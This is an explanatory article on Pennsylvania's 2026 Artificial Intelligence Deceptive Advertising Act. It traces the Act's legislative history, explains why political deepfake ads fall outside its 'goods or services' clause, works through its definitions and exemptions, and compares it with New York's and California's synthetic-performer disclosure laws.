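# Pennsylvania's 2026 law on AI in advertising: what must be labelled, and why political ads are not covered

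## What Pennsylvania enacted in October 2026, and what it did not

Pennsylvania's Act 99 of 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act, covers advertisements for goods and services. It does not require labels on political ads made with AI. State legislators have worked on a separate bill for those, but it had not become law when Governor Josh Shapiro signed Act 99.

Shapiro signed the Act on 22 October 2026, and it takes effect 60 days later, on 21 December. It requires a label only when the AI content in an ad gives consumers a false impression of the goods or services advertised. The label must tell them that the ad contains content modified or generated using AI. The rule does not cover text-only content, parody, satire or evident fiction. According to *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state attorney general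 or a district attorney can ask a court to stop an ad that breaks the rule or to impose a civil fine of up to $3,000, plus attorney fees and court costs.

As of early December, the Act has been enacted but is not yet in force. No court has interpreted it, so every account of its reach, including those by lawyers, is based only on the text.

The Act requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure when an advertiser uses "synthetic content" to create a "false consumer perception". Synthetic content means images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or significantly modified. WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026) quotes the Act's main clause in full, and it limits false consumer perceptions to those about the "nature, origin or authenticity of the goods or services being advertised". A voter's mistaken belief about a candidate does not concern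 goods or services, so an AI video of a senator taking a bribe could fool everyone who saw it and still not require a disclosure under this clause.

The Act deals with more mundane ads. WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026) describes a run of customer complaints that Philadelphia restaurants used AI images of food in their signs, social media posts and ads. Some of the restaurants denied it. The Act is meant to protect people such as diners who order from a picture of a dish that nobody cooked.

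### Generative AI, deepfakes and two kinds of ad

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing text, pictures or recordings and produces new material that resembles them. A restaurant owner can type a one-line description of a sandwich and get an image that looks like a professional photograph of it. The same tools can alter a real photograph, for instance by making the portion larger or the dining room brighter.

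The term "deepfake" is narrower and means AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The June 2025 version of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 811* (2025), the pending bill on deepfakes of candidates, defines it more exactly. The depiction must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, and producing it must depend substantially on technical means rather than on a human impersonator's skill. A comedian doing the governor's voice is therefore not making a deepfake, and neither is the restaurant with the invented sandwich, because its picture shows no real person.

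Deepfakes appear in both commercial and political advertising, and whether Act 99 applies depends on what the ad promotes. An ad with a fake clip of a film star praising a mattress is commercial because it sells mattresses. A fake clip of a governor insulting voters would appear in a political ad, meaning one that supports or attacks a candidate, party or ballot question and does not sell goods or services.

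The sponsor's identity is also a poor guide to whether the law covers an ad. If a casino company pays for commercials against a ballot question on gambling taxes, the clause that WPXI quotes would not seem to apply, because the commercials offer viewers nothing to buy. But a campaign that sells mugs to raise money, and promotes them with an AI picture that makes them look much better than they are, is advertising goods. The quoted clause does not distinguish between sellers, so a campaign's online shop may well have to follow the same rule as any other shop, even though its attack ads do not.

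### The older laws on deceptive trade

Deceptive advertising was illegal in Pennsylvania long before AI could generate images, mainly under the Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law of 1968 (the Consumer Protection Law). StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government, describes the law as a ban on "deceptive, fraudulent, or unethical methods" of gaining a business advantage or harming consumers. The law's official title, quoted in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB1598* (2023), a bill to amend the law, limits the ban to acts "in the conduct of any trade or commerce". The title also gives the attorney general and the district attorneys their powers under the law.

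The federal counterpart is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if the point matters to their choice of product. The state and federal laws each apply the same test regardless of how the advertiser made the ad, whether with a retouched photograph, a hired actor or an AI image.

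This overlap has led some lawyers to wonder how much Act 99 adds. Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (Libby O'Neill, 2026) points out that an ad that misrepresents a product is probably unlawful already under state law and Section 5, with or without AI. The older laws prohibit a business from misleading people, and Act 99 adds a duty to attach a particular statement when the business uses a particular technology with a misleading result.

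Act 99 is also a separate statute from the Consumer Protection Law, because of a committee amendment in May 2026. Riggleman (2026), in *PA Chamber memo*, urged senators to adopt that amendment on behalf of the Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry, and described the result as "a standalone act focused on deceptive uses of synthetic content in advertising". The memo focuses on terms that businesses could accept, namely a narrower scope, clearer disclosure rules, and enforcement by public officials only. It does not mention candidates, parties or campaign committees, which suggests that nobody thought the bill regulated them.

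### Why it is easy to take Act 99 for an election law

The Act's timing makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that it covers political ads. Shapiro signed it twelve days before the midterm elections of 3 November, while AI in political ads was national news. Three days before the signing, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described AI attack ads featuring defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The same day, Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks campaign advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated political ads through 11 October. Spending on those ads totalled $137 million, or roughly $620,000 an ad.

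CBS News' *AI-generated political ads have appeared in Pennsylvania* (2026), dated the day before the signing, covered an AI-generated attack ad from the campaign of Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's opponent in his race for re-election as governor. The ad contained a deepfake of Shapiro. Because he signed a law on deceptive AI advertising less than two weeks before the vote, people who followed the news loosely could understandably have connected the law to the ad.

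Taken literally, Shapiro's announcement described a broader law than the Act. In a Facebook post that WHYY quotes, he wrote that "any advertisement in the Commonwealth that uses AI technology" would now have to make its use of AI plain. But the Act requires a label only where the AI content creates a false consumer perception. Shapiro's wording would also include political ads, whereas the Act's main clause is about goods and services. The bill's sponsor, state senator Nick Pisciottano, corrected only the first of these differences when he told WHYY that the law is "specific to AI-generated content that creates a false consumer perception".

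The governor's other statement on the signing is easier to reconcile with the law's text. WPXI reports that Shapiro called the law an important step and added that "we need to do more", because Pennsylvanians worry about what AI could do to their jobs, their children's safety and "our elections". He mentions elections as one of the worries that remain, so the statement does not imply that the law covers them.

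News headlines also simplified the law. According to WPXI's headline, the state requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI, and CBS News' *Pennsylvania one of the first states to require disclosures on AI-generated ads* was just as general. Neither headline mentions elections, but both omit the phrase "goods or services", which would have kept readers from assuming that the law covers political ads. The trade press was more careful at final passage. MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026) noted that the bill would require disclosure "only in some circumstances".

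This misreading could do some harm, because a viewer who believes that every AI ad in Pennsylvania must carry a label may trust an attack ad that has none. Act 99 does not require labels on political ads. It also takes effect 48 days after the 2026 election, so it would have come too late for ads in that campaign even if it had covered candidates.

### Whether the Act's definitions could reach a campaign

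The case for reading Senate Bill 806 as a purely commercial law depends on the passages that WPXI, Loeb & Loeb and Stanciuc quote from the enacted version, Printer's No. 1808 (the legislature gives each successive print of a bill its own number). Those passages include the main clause, the wording of the label and the definition of synthetic content, but no definition of "advertisement" or "advertiser". This leaves a small gap in the argument, because statutes often define ordinary words in unexpected ways, and a broad enough definition of either term might in principle cover political campaigns.

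The gap is probably harmless because the duty arises only if an advertiser puts out an advertisement with synthetic content and that content creates a false perception about "the goods or services being advertised". A broad definition of "advertisement" would relax only the first of these conditions. Even if the definition covered yard signs and robocalls, a political ad would trigger the duty only if it misled people about goods or services it was advertising, and a typical political ad advertises none.

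A court is unlikely to accept the argument that the Act covers political ads because candidates offer services to the public and voters are in some sense consumers of government. The clause refers to a "consumer perception", and the people who wrote and passed the bill described it in terms of selling. The Pennsylvania Senate's *AI Transparency* (2026), a press release from Pisciottano's office, presented an earlier version in May as a rule for AI content "used for the sale of consumer goods and services". When the Senate passed the bill in June, City & State's *6 bills passed by PA lawmakers this week* (2026) likewise summarised it as a measure on AI content in sales and advertising. The same article separately covered two campaign finance bills that the House had approved that week, one on electronic filing and one on spending by foreign-influenced corporations. A campaign could also invoke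 the Act's exemptions for commentary, criticism, parody and satire, since it could claim that most attack ads are commentary or criticism.

House Bill 811, which legislators wrote to cover political ads, is the best evidence of what a Pennsylvania law on such ads would look like. It defines "candidate" and "campaign advertisement", the latter as a public advertisement meant to influence opinion on "legislative, administrative or electoral matters", and it lists the media that count, from mailings and telephone calls to billboards. Its definition of synthetic content is nearly the same as the one in Act 99. Both cover images, video, audio and text that a machine has significantly modified or generated, although the House bill refers to algorithms in general and Act 99 only to AI. The two measures differ in the purpose of the ads they cover. Legislators most likely intended this difference,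 since they used the phrase "campaign advertisement" in the House bill but wrote "goods or services" in Act 99.

Local reporting fits this reading. On 27 October, five days after Shapiro signed Act 99, Roach covered the Garrity ad for the public radio station WPSU as an issue the state still had no rule on (*Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads*, 2026).

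## How a general AI label became a rule about deceptive ads

Act 99 began as a bill requiring labels on AI-generated content whether or not it misled anyone. State senator Nick Pisciottano introduced it in June 2025, after a similar House bill had failed in the previous session. Eleven months later, a Senate committee rewrote it so that a business must label AI content only when the content gives consumers a false impression of what the business is selling. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry had complained since 2024 that the label proposals were not limited to deceptive content. It had also objected to private lawsuits, and its response to a competing House bill suggests that the lawsuits worried it more.

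### House Bill 1598, the 2024 version

Representative Chris Pielli, a Democrat from Chester County, introduced House Bill 1598 in August 2023. The bill would have added a new item to the Consumer Protection Law's numbered list of unfair or deceptive practices. The first text from the Pennsylvania General Assembly described the practice as creating, distributing or publishing "any content generated by artificial intelligence" without a clear and conspicuous disclosure. Legislators later added the words "knowingly or recklessly". Pielli said this would help protect news organisations that published AI content unwittingly (Scolforo, 2024, *Pennsylvania bill would require companies to tell consumers when AI has been used*).

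In the version that reached the House floor, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1598* (2024), the clause covered written text, images, audio, video "and other forms of media". It mentioned neither deception nor advertising. The only commercial limit came from the surrounding law, which applies to conduct in trade or commerce. A garden centre that used AI to write its plant-care leaflets might well have had to label them, even if every word was accurate.

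Pielli wanted the rule to be this broad. "If it's AI, it has to say it's AI," he told the House. He gave fuller reasons in 2026, when the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. House passes bill requiring disclosure of AI imagery in ads* quoted him on a later version of the bill. He said buyers are legally expected to beware, but cannot if they don't know whether what they are looking at is real. On this view, shoppers need the label on an accurate AI picture as much as on a misleading one, because they cannot tell which is which. A general rule is also simpler to apply, because a business only has to know whether AI made the content, not judge what consumers will infer from it.

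The Chamber set out its objections the day before the vote. In *Oppose H.B. 1598*, Lesher (2024) wrote that the bill did not distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive content and would therefore require disclosures across "the thousands of ways" in which people already use AI. He also objected to the lawsuits the bill would allow. Under the Consumer Protection Law, customers can sue a business themselves and may win three times their loss. Businesses face that risk for any practice legislators add to the law's list, and the Chamber's board had a standing policy against adding any.

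TechNet, a trade group that lobbies for technology companies such as Meta and Google, had more practical questions. The bill required the label when a consumer first encountered the content, and Scolforo quotes TechNet's regional director, Margaret Durkin, asking how anyone would know when that was in a football broadcast with AI-generated visual cues. She also asked whether a copywriter who got some help from AI would have to disclose it. These were fair questions, because neither use would necessarily mislead anyone and the new clause had no exception for harmless uses.

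The House passed the bill by 146 votes to 54 on 10 April 2024, with every Democrat and about half of the Republicans in favour. That total may overstate support for AI labels. A day earlier, the House had added a section to stop defendants from arguing that child sexual abuse material was legal because AI had generated it. Few legislators would have wanted to vote against that section, and Scolforo reports that the Chamber opposed only the part about notifying consumers.

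The bill then died in the Senate. *SB1044* (2023), a Senate bill from the same session with almost the same clause, did not become law either.

Pielli introduced the 2024 measure as House Bill 1598 in the 2023–24 session, according to a later Pennsylvania House press release. The House Committee on Appropriations' *Fiscal Note* on the bill uses the same number. Some accounts mistakenly call the measure House Bill 95, which is the successor he introduced in the next session.

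### Senate Bill 806 and amendment A03233

Pisciottano, a Democrat from Allegheny County, told WHYY that he was finding it harder and harder to tell real photographs and videos from AI-generated ones, and feared that this would make people easier to scam. His first proposal was similar to Pielli's. According to the summary on BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, Senate Bill 806 as introduced on 3 June 2025 would have amended the Consumer Protection Law to make it an unfair trade practice for a business to knowingly or recklessly put out AI-generated content without a clear and conspicuous label. Its definition of AI, as technology that uses "predictive algorithms" to create new content, matched the one in House Bill 1598.

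The Senate bill had a broader group of sponsors. Four of the fifteen were Republicans, including Tracy Pennycuick, who chairs the Communications and Technology Committee. That committee had to approve the bill before the full Senate could vote on it.

On 6 May 2026, the committee voted 11 to 0 to adopt amendment A03233, which replaced the bill's whole text, and then approved the amended bill by the same vote. The Pennsylvania Senate's *Communications & Technology 2025-2026*, a record of the committee's votes, describes the amendment as substituting "a standalone new act" for the change to the Consumer Protection Law. The word "deceptive" in the law's name also comes from this amendment, which, according to the agenda in the Senate Communications & Technology Committee's *Meeting to consider SB 806 and SR 244* (2026), "creates the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act".

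The most visible change was to which ads need a label. Pennycuick told KYW Newsradio that advertisers would have to mark AI-generated ads that create "a false consumer perception" of a product. The garden centre's accurate leaflets would no longer need a label. She also described an exception for satire, fiction and parody, which the First Amendment protects.

The change in enforcement was just as important to businesses. The original bill would have added unlabelled AI content to the Consumer Protection Law's list, exposing businesses to all of that law's remedies, including private lawsuits and treble damages. The amendment instead put the label rule in a standalone act with fewer remedies. Only the attorney general and the district attorneys can enforce the rule, and the act itself sets the penalties.

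Loeb & Loeb notes that Act 99 expressly preserves all other legal remedies. Someone who buys a product because of a deceptive AI picture can therefore probably still sue over the deception under the older law, but apparently cannot sue over the missing label alone.

The legislature kept much of the design of Pielli's general label but changed when businesses have to use it. His 2024 bill required a disclosure when the content was first presented and in the same medium, with audio that people could follow, on-screen text that stayed up long enough to read, and print that contrasted with its background. It also mentioned point-of-sale displays and brochures. Stanciuc lists the same requirements in Act 99.

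The Chamber welcomed the amendment. In the memo to senators quoted in the previous section, Riggleman called the new version "significantly more workable for the business community" and said it gave businesses more clarity and predictability. He praised its defined penalties, which he contrasted with "expansive liability" under the Consumer Protection Law. He supported the amendment but warned that the bill itself might still need further changes to be clear and easy to implement.

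Limiting the bill to deceptive content weakened the case for a new law. A general label would have told shoppers that AI had produced a picture even when the picture was not otherwise misleading, and they had no other way to demand that information. Loeb & Loeb points out that the narrower bill largely overlapped with the older laws. The Chamber had argued in its memos on House Bill 95 that existing law was enough to deal with deceptive conduct.

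Public descriptions of the bill did not reflect its amended text. The May press release from Pisciottano's office, which the Pennsylvania Senate published on the day of the amendment, still described a general label. In June, the Butler radio station WISR reported in *State Senate Advances AI Content Disclosure Bill* that the bill would require a disclaimer on "all AI generated content", and mentioned political ads among the problems that prompted it. By then the bill had applied only to misleading commercial ads for about five weeks.

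### House Bill 95 and private lawsuits

Pielli tried again in January 2025 with House Bill 95. Its original text has nearly the same clause as his 2024 bill, amending the Consumer Protection Law to cover any AI-generated content. The bill stayed in a House committee for more than a year while legislators worked on amendments to narrow it.

In March 2026, the Chamber supported a proposed amendment that would focus the bill on deceptive advertising content, widen the exemptions for publishers acting in good faith and give businesses 365 days to prepare (Riggleman, 2026, *Amend H.B. 95*). It still opposed the legislation because the bill kept a private right of action, which would let individuals sue. Riggleman repeated this objection on 4 May in *Oppose H.B. 95* (2026), a memo on a revised amendment. He was particularly concerned that a technical error could lead to a costly lawsuit even if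 it harmed nobody. For example, a shop might be sued for printing an otherwise correct label in type that was slightly too small.

On 5 May the House Communications and Technology Committee adopted the revised amendment, A03113, by 26 votes to 0, but approved the bill itself by 14 to 12, according to LegiScan's *PA HB95*. The Senate committee approved Senate Bill 806 unanimously the next day.

The Chamber supported the changes to Senate Bill 806 but opposed House Bill 95, citing private lawsuits. By its account, legislators had narrowed both bills to deceptive content, which suggests that the reach of the label was not its main concern. House Bill 95 also gave businesses a year to comply, while Senate Bill 806, as enacted, gave them 60 days.

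House Bill 95 had broader enforcement provisions. The Altoona Mirror reports that violations would have fallen under the Consumer Protection Law, with civil penalties of up to $1,000 per offence, or $3,000 if the victim was 60 or older. A business that ignored a court order could have faced a $5,000 fine, and the attorney general could have asked a court to bar it from operating in the state. Media companies that ran AI ads unknowingly would have been exempt.

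It is less certain how much broader the label requirement was. Pielli repeated his 2024 slogan in the Pennsylvania House's *Pielli's artificial intelligence content disclosure bill approved by Pa. House*, as though the bill still covered everything made with AI. The PA Chamber's memos describe a bill about deceptive content, and a business lobby had little reason to make a bill it opposed sound narrower than it was. But the Chamber was not entirely consistent, because after the House vote its *Last Week in the Legislature* warned of compliance burdens for "ordinary AI uses", including extra review and recordkeeping. A narrow rule could also create some of that burden, since a business has to review its AI content to find out whether any of it is misleading.

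The full House passed Pielli's House Bill 95 by 124 votes to 78 on 17 June 2026. Five days later the bill went to the Senate Communications and Technology Committee, which had rewritten Pisciottano's bill. The committee's record shows that it did not consider House Bill 95 at its meetings on 24 June and 29 September. Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and unfinished bills do not carry over to the next one. Unless the Senate took up House Bill 95 in the last two months of the session, the bill lapsed there, as Pielli's earlier one had.

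The Senate had little need to take up House Bill 95 because it had already passed a bill on the same subject, whose sponsors included the committee's chair. All 34 sponsors of House Bill 95 were Democrats and Republicans controlled the Senate, so party politics may have mattered as much as the Chamber's opposition.

### The votes on Senate Bill 806

The Senate passed Senate Bill 806 by 48 votes to 2 in June 2026. The House Communications and Technology Committee approved it on 5 October (Pennsylvania House, 2026), and the full House passed it by 163 votes to 40 two days later. Each party held about half of the 203 House seats, so the 40 votes against could not have included a majority of either party.

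| Bill | House vote | Could customers sue over a missing label? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Bill 1598 | 146–54, April 2024 | Yes | Died in the Senate |
| House Bill 95 | 124–78, June 2026 | Yes | No Senate committee action listed by 29 September 2026 |
| Senate Bill 806 | 163–40, October 2026 | Apparently not | Became Act 99 |

Senate Bill 806 won 39 more votes in the House than House Bill 95 had less than four months earlier, when the membership was nearly the same. The removal of private lawsuits is a plausible reason, since it answered the Chamber's main objection. But the Senate bill also had Republican sponsors and an almost unanimous Senate vote, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each factor mattered. The totals are also not evidence that narrowing the label won votes by itself. The broadest bill, House Bill 1598, did better in the House than the narrowed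 House Bill 95, although its section on child sexual abuse material probably helped.

News reports on the passage of Senate Bill 806 gave the vote totals without naming the members who voted no. Loeb & Loeb quotes one objection from the Senate floor, by a senator who complained that the bill did not explain what "false" meant. The firm does not name the senator or link the remark to either of the two Senate votes against the bill, so it is weak evidence of why anyone opposed it. The 40 House members who voted no may have had different reasons, such as a dislike of new rules for business or a preference for Pielli's stronger bill.

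## Which AI content the law covers

Act 99 applies to "synthetic content", which means an image, video, audio clip or text "significantly modified or generated" by AI (quoted in Stanciuc). That includes most of what a business might make with AI for an ad, from a picture of a hamburger to a jingle. The Act exempts some of this content and requires a label on the rest only if it creates a false consumer perception.

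New York and California cover a much narrower category, lifelike AI people in ads, but they require a label even if the ad is entirely accurate.

### "Significantly modified or generated"

Anything AI generated is synthetic content, however ordinary it looks. A real photograph or recording becomes synthetic content only if AI modified it "significantly". That word could also apply to "generated", but "significantly generated" makes little sense.

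Content also counts as synthetic only if AI made the change. A photograph of a hotel room that a retoucher extensively repaints by hand in an image editor is not synthetic content, but it would be if an AI tool made the same changes.

It is harder to tell how much modification is significant. Neither Stanciuc nor Loeb & Loeb mentions any measure in the Act, such as a share of the picture or a list of permitted edits. The bill's sponsor, Nick Pisciottano, told WHYY that the law does not cover "every minor digital edit". His comment helps with trivial changes, but not with those between trivial and clearly significant. He then immediately discussed false consumer perception, so he may have been describing the Act's overall effect rather than defining "significantly".

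A court could measure either the amount of change or its importance. For example, using AI to remove a crack from a photograph of a second-hand guitar alters a tiny part of the image but matters a great deal to a buyer. Replacing the grey backdrop with a white one changes most of the image but doesn't matter to buyers. Measuring importance better suits a law against deceptive ads because it covers the missing crack, but it makes the definition overlap with the false consumer perception test, which already depends on whether the AI content misleads buyers about the product.

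Lawyers have had to make a similar distinction in New York, where the law covers digital performers that a computer has "created, reproduced, or modified", without the qualifier "significantly". In *NY Enacts First-of-Its-Kind AI Disclosure Law*, Loeb & Loeb nevertheless expects the label to be necessary mainly when AI simulates or replaces a performer, and not when it is used to "simply polish existing footage". The firm's examples of simulation include inventing a person who never appeared on camera and substantially altering someone's expressions or movements. A Pennsylvania court might find this distinction useful, although it comes from lawyers' advice on a different statute.

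Act 99 and House Bill 811 define synthetic content in almost the same way as a California Assembly analysis of AB 3211, an earlier bill on watermarks for AI output. Because nearly the same definition is used for watermarks, election deepfakes and commercial ads, it was probably not written with retouched product photographs in mind.

### The three exemptions

In his memo supporting the May 2026 amendment, Riggleman listed added exemptions among its improvements. The enacted version has three.

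The first is for content that is evidently fictional. The word "evidently" suggests that the audience must be able to recognise the fiction from the ad itself. A dragon heating a tin of soup would qualify, but an invented but plausible restaurant dining room would not, even if the owner never meant anyone to take it literally.

The second exemption covers parody, satire, commentary and criticism. It could matter in commercial advertising because businesses often criticise their competitors. A burger chain could run an AI image of a rival's burger looking grey and shrivelled, call the image criticism and leave off the label. A court might decide that the exemption protects comment on a product but not invented evidence about it. The rival could still complain under the older laws on deceptive advertising, which the Act leaves in place.

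The third exemption covers content limited to text, even though the definition of synthetic content includes text. The two provisions are consistent if AI-written text counts when it appears with pictures or sound but not when it appears alone. On this reading, an AI-written email without pictures is exempt, but if AI writes "handmade in Vermont" across a photograph of a mattress, those words are synthetic content and the exemption does not apply.

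Whether the law covers the mattress slogan depends on whether the exemption requires the whole ad to be text or only the AI-made part. Stanciuc's article describes the exemption once as applying to text-only ads and once as applying to "content limited to text". If only the AI-made part must be text, the slogan is exempt, because the photograph beside it is real. But including text in the definition would then have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make a word in a statute redundant. It therefore seems better to read the exemption as requiring the whole ad to be text, which means the law covers the slogan. This reading also fits the Pennsylvania Senate press release of May 2026, which listed text along with images, audio and video as material the bill would cover.

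Loeb & Loeb's summary of the Act mentions only images, video and audio. This is a reasonable rough guide for advertisers, since standalone text is exempt, but it could mislead a retailer who puts AI-written claims on real photographs.

### Six test cases

The table gives the likeliest answers for six common uses of AI. It does not show which of them need a label.

| Content in the ad | Synthetic content? | Does an exemption apply? |
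|---|---|---|
| Photograph with colours corrected by AI | Usually not | Not needed |
| Photograph with a background extended by AI | Probably | No |
| AI voice-over | Yes | No |
| AI-drawn cartoon mascot | Yes | Yes, as evident fiction |
| AI-written product description | Yes | Only if the text stands alone |
| Lifelike AI spokesperson | Yes | No |

Ordinary colour correction adjusts what the camera recorded and adds nothing to it. Many phones do it automatically, so a definition that included it would cover a large share of product photographs. But if a court looks at the importance of the change, a correction that turns a brown steak red may well be significant.

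Designers use AI to extend backgrounds, for example to fit a square photograph into a wide banner. AI generates the added strip, so the strip by itself is synthetic content, whether or not it is significant. If a court considered the photograph as a whole, the result would depend on what AI added. Adding a little more studio wall is probably not a significant modification, but adding a beach outside a hotel window is.

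An AI voice-over is AI-generated audio, so the text exemption does not apply, even though the voice is reading text aloud. It is less clear how the law treats a human actor reading a script that AI wrote. The recording is probably not synthetic content, because a human voiced it and the audience never sees the AI-written text.

The cartoon mascot is exempt because viewers know it isn't real, but other things in the same picture may not be. If the mascot holds a photorealistic AI-generated hamburger, viewers may think the hamburger is the real product, and a court could treat it separately from the mascot.

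The exemption is of limited use to online shops for product descriptions, because a typical product page has photographs, so its AI-written description does not stand alone. The exemption is more useful for search ads, plain emails and classified listings.

An advertiser could argue, though weakly, that a lifelike AI spokesperson is also evidently fictional, since viewers know that people in commercials play parts. A viewer may realise that the dentist recommending a toothpaste is an actor and still believe that the actor is a real person.

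### New York's synthetic performer law

Of those six kinds of content, New York's law covers only the lifelike spokesperson. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025, and BillTrack50's *NY S08420* (2025) lists it as taking effect 180 days later, which was 9 June 2026. PYMNTS's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law Raises Compliance Stakes for Advertisers* (2026) reported that week that the new obligations were beginning.

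New York's law requires a conspicuous disclosure when a commercial ad includes a synthetic performer. The statutory definition, quoted in National Law Review, covers a digital asset intended to give the impression of a human performance by someone "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A deepfake of a film star is therefore outside that law, although it counts as synthetic content in Pennsylvania. The law firm Cooley explains in *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* that other laws, such as those on the right of publicity, already protect identifiable people.

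New York's definition is wider than Pennsylvania's in one respect, because it includes performers made with any "software algorithm". A digital human made with conventional visual-effects software therefore counts even if nobody used AI. New York's statute does not define "performer" or "performance", and Cooley thinks the terms could cover digital extras as well as the main actors.

The duty falls on a business that produces or creates an ad for its goods or services, and only if it has actual knowledge that a synthetic performer appears in the ad. A shop that licensed a stock video without knowing that the customer in it was synthetic would not have to label the ad. This protects honest advertisers, but it also gives others a reason not to ask their suppliers. Cooley advises companies to write contracts that require agencies and AI vendors to identify synthetic performers at the start.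 Pennsylvania's law gives advertisers less room to avoid asking, because by Stanciuc's account it also covers reckless use.

New York exempts audio ads, so radio and podcast ads can use AI voices without a label, according to National Law Review. It also exempts ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. Ads for films, games and other expressive works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and billboard companies are not liable for merely carrying an ad.

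A first violation of New York's law can cost $1,000 and each later one $5,000. Loeb & Loeb points out that the law also covers ads made outside New York, so a Philadelphia clothing shop that advertises in New York City has had to follow it since June.

### California's Senate Bill 1050

Loeb & Loeb's comment on Act 99 refers to similar laws on synthetic performers in New York and California. The California law is almost certainly Senate Bill 1050, "False advertising: synthetic performers", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 16 September 2026, about five weeks before the comment. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 is a worse match. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), it requires AI companies to provide watermarks and detection tools.

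The final text of the California bill, given in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure when an ad "prominently includes a synthetic performer". The performer must be at least partly created by generative AI and must realistically resemble a human, but not one who can be identified as a particular person. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, describe this as a realistic but nonexistent person, "not a stylized android". The label must say something close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The bill sets no start date, so it takes effect on California's usual default date, 1 January 2027, eleven days after Act 99.

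California's law covers voices as well as figures. An earlier version of the bill exempted audio-only ads, as New York does, but legislators removed that exemption. An AI voice-over in a radio spot will therefore need a label in California even if the product claims are true. The law still exempts expressive works, and its translation exemption also covers accessibility features.

Jablon and Malouf point out that New York's law lacks the "prominently" limit in Pennsylvania's. That limit may exclude few performers, because a performer counts as prominent if it demonstrates the product in the foreground, delivers the sales message, or is merely "illustrating or reacting to" that message. A synthetic crowd that cheers when the announcer names the price could qualify.

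TechNet (2026), the trade group that had questioned Pennsylvania's 2024 bill, objected to a California bill in a joint alert to legislators there. It argued that the bill would require labels on ads "that deceive no one", and that so many labels would make the important ones less effective. It wanted the bill to require labels only for AI uses likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about the goods or services. It also asked that only the attorney general enforce the law, after allowing 30 days to correct an ad.

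California's legislature did not make those changes. A violation there counts as false advertising, and the rule is enforced through the state's unfair competition law. TechNet and Jablon and Malouf both say this allows private lawsuits. Act 99 is much closer to what TechNet requested, both on when a label is needed and on who can enforce the rule.

The two states disagree about what counts as deception. Pennsylvania's Act concerns the goods and services, so an AI salesperson matters only if it leaves viewers with a false idea of what is for sale. According to the California bill's opening findings, consumers have a substantial interest in knowing about any synthetic performer that could pass for human, whatever it is selling. Newsom said that people deserve to know when the person selling them something "isn't a person at all". His office also presented the bill as a protection for creative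 workers, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, sponsored it and helped to write it.

### One coat, three laws

A retailer might make a ten-second online video of a woman walking down a street in a green wool coat by filming the real coat on a stand and using AI to generate the woman and the street. The coat in the video would match the one in the shop in colour, cut and fabric.

In New York the retailer has to disclose the synthetic performer, and it cannot claim it didn't know she was synthetic because it created her. In California it will have to disclose her from January because she is in the foreground showing off the product. In Pennsylvania the video is synthetic content and no exemption applies, but the retailer probably doesn't need a label because viewers are mistaken about the woman, not the coat.

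If the retailer instead films a real woman and uses AI to make a polyester coat look like wool, New York and California do not require a synthetic performer label. Pennsylvania does require a label if the change is significant, because the ad gives viewers a false idea of the coat.

California's law is less clear than New York's about a still photograph of the AI-generated woman. New York's definition includes a purely "visual performance", so a modelling shot probably counts there. California's definition of a performer also mentions visual performances, and its definition of an advertisement ends with the broad words "other representation". But most of the advertisement definition is about audio and video, and the Governor of California describes the law as applying to "any video or audio advertisement". A retailer that uses AI models only in its catalogue photographs could therefore argue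 that the California law does not apply to it.

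## When a label is required: the "false consumer perception" test

Under Act 99, a business must label synthetic content only if it uses the content "in a manner that creates a false consumer perception". The perception must concern the "nature, origin or authenticity of the goods or services being advertised", as Loeb & Loeb quotes the Act. The clause plainly covers an ad in which AI makes a polyester coat look like wool. It is much less clear whether it covers an ad in which AI depicts a wool coat accurately but shoppers mistake the image for a photograph.

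If the clause covers accurate pictures like that one, most shops that use lifelike AI pictures of their stock will need labels. Otherwise, a business that never misleads its customers faces little risk under the Act.

### The words of the clause

An ad needs a label only if the synthetic content itself creates the false perception. Suppose a furniture shop films a table from its good side to hide a scratch, and sets the video to AI-generated music. The camera angle gives shoppers a false idea of the table, and the music does not add to it. The shop does not need an AI label, though it may have broken the older laws on deception.

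The word "creates" may also make a case harder to prove than under the older laws. The Consumer Protection Law's list of banned practices ends with a catch-all for deceptive conduct that "creates a likelihood of confusion or of misunderstanding" (another bill from the 2025–26 session reproduces the text). The clause in Act 99 does not mention likelihood. Read literally, it applies only if consumers actually form a false belief, which a prosecutor would need complaints, testimony or a survey to show. But the label has to appear the first time consumers see the content, before anyone can know what they will believe. That timing makes more sense if the duty depends on what consumers are likely to believe, so a court may well read the clause that way.

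The clause also does not specify how many consumers must be mistaken, or how sensible they must be. Courts applying general deception law ask what a reasonable consumer would believe, and a Pennsylvania judge would probably do the same here. Otherwise a shop would need a label whenever even one gullible customer misread a picture.

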